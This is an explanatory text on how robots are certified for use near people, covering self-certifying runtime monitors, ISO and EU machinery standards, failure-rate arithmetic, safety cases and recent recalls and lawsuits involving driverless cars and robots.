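Every safeguard discussed so far depends on assumptions about the robot and its surroundings, such as a minimum braking rate or a working sensor, which can stop being true after the robot is certified. In *Train robots to self-certify their safe operation*, a short letter to *Nature*, Robu, Flynn and Lane (2018) propose that robots in dangerous places such as offshore wind farms should have to check these assumptions themselves, by collecting data as they work and comparing them with their mission plans.

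*Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, by Fisher, Collins and colleagues, turns the idea into a software design. In their sense, a self-certifying robot assesses whether it is still within the bounds under which it was certified. They don't expect it to recertify itself after leaving them. The design has a safety model, which lists the assumptions and limits from the original certification, and a self model, which describes how each component should work. For example, if a sensor that should report 20 times a second reports only 10 times, the robot can conclude that the sensor is faulty and alert its operator, slow down or rely on another sensor.

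Their main example is an unmanned aircraft that has to send its status to the ground at least once a second. In the notation of temporal logic, the rule is

$$\Box\, \Diamond_{\le 1}\ \text{send(status)}$$

which means that at every moment, the aircraft will send its status within the next second. When the aircraft detects damage to its antenna, a runtime monitor concludes that it can no longer send anything and has therefore broken the rule. The decision-making program then looks for another way to communicate or, at worst, makes an emergency landing.

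The monitor's conclusion doesn't follow, because the self model defines a working antenna as one that can both send and receive, and a damaged antenna may have lost only the ability to receive. Fisher and colleagues let the decision-making program detect this afterwards, but by then the monitor has reported a critical failure. If a model of two short formulas can cause a false alarm, a model that engineers extract by hand from a long safety case (the written argument that a system is safe enough for its use) will probably cause more. The proposal includes no trials, so the number is unknown.

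Checking assumptions while the robot runs works very well for some of them. The delivery robot could measure its deceleration at every ordinary stop and drive more slowly once the brakes or the floor no longer provided the deceleration assumed in its safety proof. It could still hit a wall if the first wet patch it met lay directly in front of one. Checking for glass is harder, because lidar readings from a glass wall can look like those from an open corridor. And if the people who certified the robot never wrote down that the walls must be opaque, its safety model contains no such assumption to check.

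## How robots are certified for use near people

Much of certification consists of writing down assumptions about a robot and its surroundings and finding evidence for them. For example, suppose a manufacturer makes a one-armed wheeled robot that carries parts between machines in a factory. A learned policy moves the arm and the wheels, while a laser scanner with a conventional safety circuit stops them when somebody comes too close. The robot works well, and the manufacturer now wants to sell it to a care home, where it would bring laundry to the rooms and hand drinks to residents.

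### Approval for the factory

The manufacturer starts with a risk assessment. ISO 12100, the general standard for machine safety, divides the work roughly as follows:

1. State the machine's limits: what it is for, who will use it and where.
2. List the hazards in every phase of its life, including cleaning and repair.
3. Estimate each risk from how bad the harm could be and how likely it is.
4. Reduce the risks that are too high, by changing the design if possible and otherwise by adding safeguards, and warn people about whatever remains.
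5. Repeat until the remaining risks are acceptable.

These steps require people who can imagine what the robot might do, and a hazard that nobody imagines gets no safeguard.

For the arm, the engineers follow ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot and Part 2 covers its installation. According to OEM Magazine's *ISO Publishes New Industrial Robot Safety Standards*, the current edition is the first major revision since 2011 and took nearly eight years. The new edition adds cybersecurity measures, guidelines for robots that work alongside people, and explicit requirements for functional safety. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on the correct operation of a control system, such as the circuit that stops this robot's motors.

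But this arm moves around on a wheeled base, and according to an ISO proposal for a further standard, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of mobility. ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks and may apply to the base. ISO is preparing a standard for industrial mobile robots, ISO 26058-1, but has listed it only as a working draft. So even in the factory, the manufacturer has to combine standards that don't quite fit the machine.

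The evidence and the people who judge it change as the robot moves from the drawing board to the care home:

| Step | Evidence | Who judges it |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Risk assessment, calculations, tests of the stop functions | The manufacturer, plus an independent body for some machines |
| Installation in the factory | Stopping distances and contact forces measured on site | The company that installs the robot |
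| Work in the factory | Workplace risk assessment, staff training, inspections | The employer, whom labour inspectors can check |
| Sale to care homes | New risk assessment for new users and rooms | The manufacturer again, often with a test laboratory |
| Work in the care home | Assessment of the residents, floors and doors | The care home and the authorities that oversee it |

In the European Union, the CE mark on most machines is the manufacturer's own declaration that the machine meets legal requirements. The law does not require an independent body to certify this factory robot, but many manufacturers pay a test laboratory for a certificate because their customers ask for one.

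### Writing down the environment

The manufacturer could not show that the robot is safe in every possible room, so it narrows the claim. The intended use states what the robot is for. The operational design domain, a term from driverless cars, states the conditions under which the robot should operate. For the factory robot, these might be a level, dry concrete floor, opaque walls, normal indoor lighting and trained adults. The intended use and the operational design domain together define the environment class $\mathcal{E}$ that the evidence has to cover.

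Somebody then has to keep the robot inside this class. Let $q$ be the share of its working time that the robot spends outside its domain. If it has dangerous failures at the rate $\lambda_{\text{in}}$ inside and $\lambda_{\text{out}}$ outside, the overall rate is

$$\lambda = (1-q)\,\lambda_{\text{in}} + q\,\lambda_{\text{out}}$$

A robot might fail once per million hours inside its domain, on dry floors, and once per thousand hours outside it, on wet ones. If the floor is wet 1% of the time and nobody stops the robot, it will fail about 11 times per million hours overall. Ten of those failures will happen on the wet floor, where the evidence doesn't apply, and further testing on dry floors would not prevent them.

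The factory can keep $q$ small because it has cleaning schedules, floor markings and a supervisor who can send people for training. The draft standard for mobile robots defines an industrial environment as a workplace where the public has no access or only restricted access, so the claim does not have to cover children, visitors or most frail people.

The service-robot standard ISO 13482 (ISO, 2014) covers robots used for their intended purpose or under reasonably foreseeable conditions. A manufacturer therefore can't exclude every awkward condition by mentioning it in the manual. In a care home, for example, spilt tea is foreseeable, so a "dry floors only" label is a poor way to deal with it.

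### The same push in a care home

Moving a robot changes the risk even if the machine stays the same. ISO 13849-1, a general standard for safety-related controls, gives a simple method for deciding how reliable a safety function has to be. Engineers ask whether the possible injury is slight or serious, whether people are near the hazard rarely or often, and whether they could avoid it. The answers determine a performance level from a to e, and each level has a range of permitted failure rates.

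Suppose that the scanner's stop function fails and the robot pushes somebody at low speed:

| | Factory | Care home |
|---|---|---|
| Likely injury | Slight: a bruise | Serious: a broken hip |
| People nearby | Often | Often |
| Can they avoid it? | Usually, by stepping aside | Hardly, with a walking frame |
| Required level | b | e |
| Dangerous failures per million hours | 3 to 10 | 0.01 to 0.1 |

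The same push therefore requires a stop function that fails at least 30 times less often. Standards for particular robots can also set a function's level directly, so a manufacturer can't always rely on this method alone.

The level measures failures of the stop function itself, such as a broken wire or a faulty chip. If a working scanner misses a resident lying on the floor because its beam passes above them, that does not count as a failure. Calculating a rate for such misses would require knowing how often residents lie in the robot's path, which depends on the care home.

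### Rules for service robots

For a robot in the care home, the manufacturer uses ISO 13482 instead of ISO 10218. The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 excludes industrial robots, toys, military robots, robots faster than 20 km/h and robots that are medical devices. Because of the last exclusion, the rules can depend on how the manufacturer words the robot's intended use. ISO 13482 applies if the stated use is handing out drinks, but the same robot with the same policy may count as a medical device, with different rules and assessors, if the manufacturer says that reaching for the cup helps stroke patients recover the use of a hand.

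BSI, the British standards organisation, says a risk assessment under ISO 13482 should include battery charging, exposure to water, falling over, navigation errors and incorrect decisions by the robot. Incorrect decisions are harder to assess than battery hazards, because engineers can look up how a lithium battery burns but have no similar reference for predicting which wrong decisions a neural network will make in a particular dining room.

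ISO is replacing the 2014 edition of ISO 13482. In June 2026, the new edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was a final draft awaiting formal approval. It covers personal and commercial use, addresses the conditions of physical contact with people, and includes more on functional safety. The testing company Intertek already advertises a webinar on "EN ISO 13482:2026" in its *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, so the new edition is either very close to publication or already out. UL 3300 is among the North American requirements for such robots.

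In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher in South Korea, criticises the revision. The draft covers identifying hazards, assessing risks and scenarios of use, but Lee objects that it sets no limits, proposes no test methods and has no means of enforcement. The complaint about enforcement seems misplaced, since enforcement is up to governments, not ISO. The missing limits and tests are a more serious problem, because two manufacturers could assess the same robot for the same care home, reach opposite conclusions about whether its risks are acceptable, and both claim to have followed the standard.

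Some of the factory evidence may eventually apply to service robots. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, a working draft, would set common requirements for industrial and service robots. It describes service robots as something people of any age or ability may use. The factory evidence is weakest for this broader group, because everyone who worked near the robots in factories was a trained adult.

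### Nobody controls a home

A care home has a manager who can replace the glass doors, choose the flooring and tell the staff to switch the robot off when they mop. If the manufacturer next sells the robot to private households, nobody does these things reliably. The owner has probably not read the manual, and may move a mirror, buy a rug or get a dog.

A list of reasonable conditions can also exclude many homes. If an operational design domain has ten independent conditions and each holds in 95% of homes, all ten hold in only about 60% of homes. The manufacturer can drop some conditions, but must then show that the robot is safe without them. It can also keep them and send someone to inspect each home before delivery, much as MiR's customers test the brakes on site. However, the home may be tidier than usual during the inspection, and the conditions may not hold at other times.

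The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 extends its protection beyond people, where appropriate, to pets and property, which it calls "safety-related objects". A claim about this robot in a home may therefore have to cover cases such as a cat asleep in the laundry basket.

Manufacturers can make a robot so light, slow and weak that its contact with people stays within the applicable force limits almost regardless of what it does. This is difficult for a robot that must be strong enough to lift a full laundry basket.

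### Robots that need power to stay upright

If the manufacturer replaces the wheels with legs, existing standards cover the robot less fully. According to ISO's proposal for a standard on balancing robots, the standard for driverless trucks excludes such robots, the one for industrial robots doesn't cover mobility, and ISO 13482 doesn't cover factories. Prather, in *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, ranks falling as the first safety concern with humanoid robots and finds that no current standard fully addresses it. He works for ASTM, another standards organisation, and suggests that bodies like his should define how to measure stability, while ISO and its American counterpart set rules for what a robot must do when it starts to lose its balance. That division makes sense, since a limit on falling means little until people agree on how hard to push the robot in the test.

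The new standard, ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, will apply to any robot that needs active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whether it has two legs, four legs or wheels. In June 2026 it was a committee draft, an early stage at which national standards bodies comment. Novanta, a company involved in developing the standard, reports in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, so the standard should appear around mid-2028. A second part, on installing these robots for particular jobs, is to follow.

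Even when finished, the standard won't cover the care home, because it applies only to workplaces closed to the public, which includes residents and their visitors. For other places, the draft refers manufacturers to standards such as ISO 13482. Some companies plan to sell humanoid robots to households first and factories later, but the people writing the standard are starting with workplaces.

### European law from January 2027

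Unlike most standards, the law is mandatory. The EU's Machinery Regulation replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. There is no transition period, according to *UK machinery legislation* by the law firm Gowling WLG. The regulation lists riskier machines in Parts A and B of its Annex I. A notified body, an independent assessor approved by a government, must always take part in assessing Part A machines. Manufacturers may assess Part B machines themselves if they fully apply harmonised standards, which are European standards that the EU has formally listed as sufficient to meet the law.

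The draft minutes of MEG (2026), the EU's expert group on machinery, add that those standards must cover all the relevant requirements. As of April 2026, the European Commission had not published its first list under the new regulation but called doing so a priority.

A European Parliament summary lists six categories in Part A. Four cover familiar dangers such as vehicle lifts and cartridge-powered nail guns. The other two cover software with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions", either as a separate safety component or built into a machine.

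The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". A narrow reading covers only networks that keep learning after the sale. A broad reading also covers networks whose behaviour evolved during training and that the manufacturer then froze. The choice matters because nearly all networks in products today are frozen. The narrow reading would also be odd for safety purposes, since it is still unknown what a frozen network will do in a new room.

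On either reading, software has to ensure a safety function to put a robot in Part A. In the care robot, the learned policy decides where to go and what to grasp, while a conventional scanner and circuit stop the robot. The policy is by far the hardest part to predict, but it probably doesn't put the robot in Part A. If the manufacturer replaced the scanner with a neural network that recognises people in camera images, a notified body would probably have to examine that network.

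There is a good argument for assessing only the safeguard. If it works whatever the policy does, an assessor doesn't need to examine the policy and can spend their limited time on the part that everybody's safety depends on. The argument fails for harm that the safeguard can't prevent. For example, the scanner won't stop the robot from handing hot tea to a resident who can't hold a cup.

The manufacturer must still consider the policy in its own risk assessment. *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* explains that the assessment must cover the machine's whole life, including its intended evolution and its level of autonomy. The article concludes that the regulation does not regulate robots comprehensively, but describes a minimum level of safety as a sensible place to start.

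### What the 2026 omnibus changed

Until July 2026, a robot with a high-risk AI component was subject to two sets of European Union rules, those for machinery and those of the AI Act. An amending law known as the digital omnibus then moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. Products under Section B are subject to only a handful of the Act's provisions, including one on tests in real-world conditions, instead of the full requirements for high-risk systems that apply under Section A.

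The Commission must reintroduce the requirements by writing them into the Machinery Regulation itself, and the new rules must apply by 2 August 2028. They have to reflect the AI Act's provisions on matters such as risk management, training data, human oversight, accuracy, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. The provision on data may matter most for robots. It requires the data to take account of the specific setting where people will use the system, so a manufacturer with recordings only from factories would have trouble defending their use for a care home.

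In *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), EUROGIP, a French body that deals with occupational risks, expects that a manufacturer will in principle need one conformity assessment instead of two, but says the real effect depends on rules the Commission has yet to write. The Machinery Regulation will apply without those rules for about 18 months after January 2027, although its general safety requirements will be in force. The AI Act's own rules for high-risk systems in products also start on 2 August 2028, so the rules for machinery will start no later than those for other products. In the meantime, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains, a manufacturer can use standards listed under the AI Act to show that it meets the corresponding machinery requirements.

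Under the omnibus, software that only adds convenience is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The care robot's policy probably is a safety component by that test, since its failure could make the robot drive into somebody. But the AI Act counts such software as high-risk only if the law also requires an independent assessment of the product. If the policy doesn't put the robot in Part A, the high-risk rules, including the new ones of 2028, may not apply to the policy either.

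### Three million hours

A sceptical buyer might ask the manufacturer to skip the paperwork and just test the robot until everybody is convinced. Suppose that the target is fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, the upper end of performance level d. The zero-failure bound for trials also works with hours in place of runs. At a constant failure rate $\lambda$, the probability of no failure in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$, which falls to 5% at

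$$T = \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda} \approx 3.0 \times 10^6 \text{ hours}$$

One robot would need to work continuously for about 340 years, or about 3 million hours, without a dangerous failure. A hundred robots would need under three and a half years, or about 15 years if each worked 2,000 hours a year. One failure would raise the total to about 4.7 million hours.

Test hours count only for the software that ran during them and for conditions like those in which the robot will be used, so three million hours in factories would prove little about care homes. A manufacturer that updates its policy every month can never finish the test unless it can show that each update does not raise the failure rate. Nobody knows how to show this in general for a neural network.

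Engineers reach such low rates for hardware by calculation instead. Suppose that either of two separate circuits can stop the motors, that each fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours, and that the robot tests both every 24 hours. The motors become unstoppable only if both circuits fail between two tests, which happens at a rate of about

$$\lambda^2 T_{\text{test}} = (10^{-5})^2 \times 24 = 2.4 \times 10^{-9} \text{ per hour}$$

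Showing that a circuit fails no more than once in 100,000 hours takes 300,000 hours of testing, which 100 circuits on a test bench can complete in about four months. The calculated rate at which both circuits fail assumes that their failures are independent. If 2% of failures disable both at once, for example through a shared power supply, the rate is about 0.2 per million hours. That is more than 80 times the calculated value but still within the target.

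Multiplying failure rates is less reliable for a policy and a scanner, because the same situation can make both fail. Suppose the policy would drive into somebody once per 100 hours if nothing stopped it, and the scanner misses one person in 10,000. Multiplying the two gives one collision per million hours. The manufacturer could test both numbers with 300 hours of driving and 30,000 staged approaches, provided that no failures occurred. But if in 1% of the dangerous cases the person is lying on the floor, where the policy doesn't recognise a human shape and the scanner's beam passes overhead, there will be a collision every 10,000 hours, which is 100 times the target rate. An engineer can find a power supply shared by two circuits on the wiring diagram, but no diagram shows which situations would make both the policy and the scanner fail.

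### The pilot in the calculation

Certification targets can also contain assumptions that stop being true once a machine makes its own decisions. Harper, in *Challenges for Designing Intelligent Systems for Safety Critical Applications*, found one in the European guidance for large aircraft in 2000. The guidance derives its limit on catastrophic failures as follows:

1. Large aircraft have about one fatal accident per million flying hours.
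2. About 10% of these accidents result from failures of the aircraft's systems.
3. An aircraft has perhaps 100 possible system failures that could cause one.
4. Each of them may therefore occur at most once per billion hours:

$$\frac{10^{-6} \times 0.1}{100} = 10^{-9} \text{ per hour}$$

The other 90% of accidents come from human error, weather and similar causes. Harper points out that this split assumes a pilot, who handles everything outside the aircraft while the systems only carry out commands. Once software decides where to fly, it can also make the pilot's mistakes, which the calculation doesn't include.

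The care robot has the same problem on a smaller scale. It does the work of a porter pushing a trolley. When a trolley injures someone, it is usually because the porter was looking the other way, and rarely because a wheel fell off. A standard that limits how often the robot's brakes and circuits fail deals thoroughly with equipment faults but hardly at all with whether the robot notices and avoids people, as the porter had to.

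Harper also doubts that anyone can claim one failure per billion hours for autonomous behaviour, because some external disturbances are so large that no decision would be right. The example is an Airbus A320 that overran the runway at Warsaw in 1993. Air traffic control had given the pilots wrong information about the wind, so the aircraft landed too fast and with its weight unevenly distributed on its wheels. The braking system was designed not to engage until the weight settled, because braking on one side can throw an aircraft off the runway. By the time it engaged, too little runway was left. Harper thinks the system had no design flaw. This is debatable, because a specification that leaves an aircraft without brakes on a runway is at least incomplete. But the aircraft had landed faster than its certificate allowed, so in today's terms it had left its operational design domain without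 anyone on board knowing.

Harper therefore concludes, as a practical rule, that if the surroundings alone cause a certain rate of accidents, there may be little point in reducing the robot's internal failures much below a tenth of that rate. If the surroundings cause ten accidents per million hours and internal failures cause one, the total is 11. Making the robot's internals ten times as reliable lowers the total only to 10.1, so the money would be better spent on improving the surroundings, such as the floors.

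Harper argues more broadly that software engineers have good methods for building a system to its specification but lack a science that predicts which behaviour will be safe. Such a science would not have to be perfect, since flight-control programs still use Newton's mechanics even though Einstein's is more accurate. Harper suggests that engineers discuss how many serious attempts at refutation a theory of behaviour should survive before anyone relies on it. More bluntly, Harper advised people who needed a product immediately to remove the AI, isolate it behind conventional safety equipment, or withdraw from the project. Twenty-six years later, the care robot takes the second approach, with its scanner and stop circuit.

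### Making the case

Since neither testing nor calculation is enough on its own, manufacturers of complex systems increasingly combine them in a safety case. The argument starts from a main claim, such as "the robot can hand drinks to residents of this home without unacceptable risk", and divides it into smaller claims that somebody can support:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The robot stops before it reaches a person it has detected | Proof, plus brake tests on each type of floor |
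| It detects people, including those sitting or lying down | Trials with volunteers and dummies |
| Contact with the arm doesn't injure a resident | Force measurements, with lower limits for frail people |
| It stays within its operational design domain | Floor survey, staff rules about spills, a monitor for wheel slip |
| It gives hot drinks only to people who can hold them | Simulation and supervised trials |

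Laying out the argument exposes its weak points. The last row, for example, looks much less convincing than the first, and a reviewer can ask for more evidence. The proof in the first row assumes a minimum braking rate, so it also depends on the fourth row. The weakness of a safety case is that the manufacturer writes it and wants it to succeed. Reviewers are decent at finding faults in the argument they are given, but much worse at noticing that a row is missing.

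Matt Webster and colleagues (2020) developed what they call a corroborative approach to combining evidence. To test a robot that hands an object to a person during assembly work, they checked a mathematical model of the task, ran automatically generated tests in a simulator and experimented with a real robot. When two methods disagreed, they took this as a sign that a model, a test or the requirement itself was wrong, corrected it and repeated the work. For the care robot, a proof might show that the gripper never opens before the resident holds the cup. A trial might then show it opening when a sleeve brushes the sensor, because the model treated any pressure as a grip.

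Agreement between the three methods is weaker evidence of safety when the methods share assumptions. If each method misses 20% of faults, and they miss them independently, fewer than 1% of faults go undetected. But if half of each method's misses come from the same assumption, such as that residents' hands are dry, at least 10% of faults go undetected, and the methods agree on these faults because they all miss them.

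Fisher and colleagues propose dividing the robot into three layers: reactions, such as braking and balancing; rules, such as staying out of a room when the door is closed; and principles, for cases where the rules conflict or run out. Regulators already know how to assess a machine's reactions. Testing the rules could resemble a professional examination, and they note that craft guilds have vouched for people's skills since the 12th century. Assessors would also sometimes need to know why a system acted. For example, speeding because the car has the wrong speed limit stored is a different problem from speeding to avoid a crash.

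The framework suits robots whose programs have these layers. A single network that turns camera images into movements doesn't have them, and nobody can read the rule about closed doors in it. Fisher and colleagues also concede that engineers can't yet convert written standards into formal specifications that a tool can check, and that most standards contain little about autonomy or uncertainty.

### Recalls and lawsuits

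Driverless cars provide the clearest public record of behaviour that their makers had not foreseen, partly because companies in the United States must report crashes to the road safety regulator. In May 2025, Waymo recalled the software of about 1,200 driverless taxis after a series of minor collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers, in which nobody was hurt. A chain across a driveway, like a glass wall in the path of a delivery robot, is easy to overlook as a hazard until there is a collision. In December 2025, Waymo announced another recall because its cars had passed school buses that had stopped with their lights flashing, breaking a simple rule even though the fleet had driven many millions of miles. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported that this had continued after a software update meant to prevent it.

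For robots with arms and legs, the record consists largely of lawsuits, where the facts are often disputed. In November 2025, Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the humanoid robot company Figure, sued the company for dismissing him. He alleged that he had warned its managers that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull, and that one had malfunctioned and cut a gash in a steel refrigerator door. He also alleged that the company weakened a safety plan after showing it to investors. Figure denied the allegations and said it had dismissed him for poor performance. The dispute concerns the first row of the table of evidence and judges, where the manufacturer assesses its own design and outsiders may never see the result.

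Another case from 2025 involves an ordinary factory robot with no learned policy. A technician, Peter Hinterdobler, sued Tesla and the robot's maker, FANUC, for $51 million. According to his complaint, he was helping to take a robot apart in 2023 when its arm swung without warning and knocked him unconscious. A risk assessment that covered only the robot's normal work would have missed this danger.
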